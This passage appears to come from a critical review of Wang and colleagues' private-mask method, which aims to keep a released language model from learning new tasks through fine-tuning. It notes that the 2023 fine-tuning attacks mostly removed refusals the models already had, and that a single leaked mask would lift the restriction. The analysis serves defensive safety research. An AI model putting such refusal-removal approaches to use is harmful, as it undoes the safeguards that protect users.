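An attacker without the mask could still teach the model four of the five tasks, though less well than usual. Varying the learning rate or training for longer did not close the gap. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to chance on several of these tasks and so had little ability to lose, which limits the support for Wang and colleagues' claim that the method preserves the released model's abilities. Their pretraining run covered only about 164 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of what the largest DETER model received.

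They give safety as one reason for the method but did not fine-tune the model on harmful data. GLUE tasks require a model to learn a new skill, whereas the attacks of 2023 mostly recovered abilities that models already had. A defence that makes new skills harder to learn might not make refusals harder to remove.

The private mask also lacks the selectivity that defines NTL, because it has no target domain. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as an attacker until the developer gave the hospital the mask. The developer would have to decide whom to trust with the mask, and a single leaked copy would remove the restriction for everyone.
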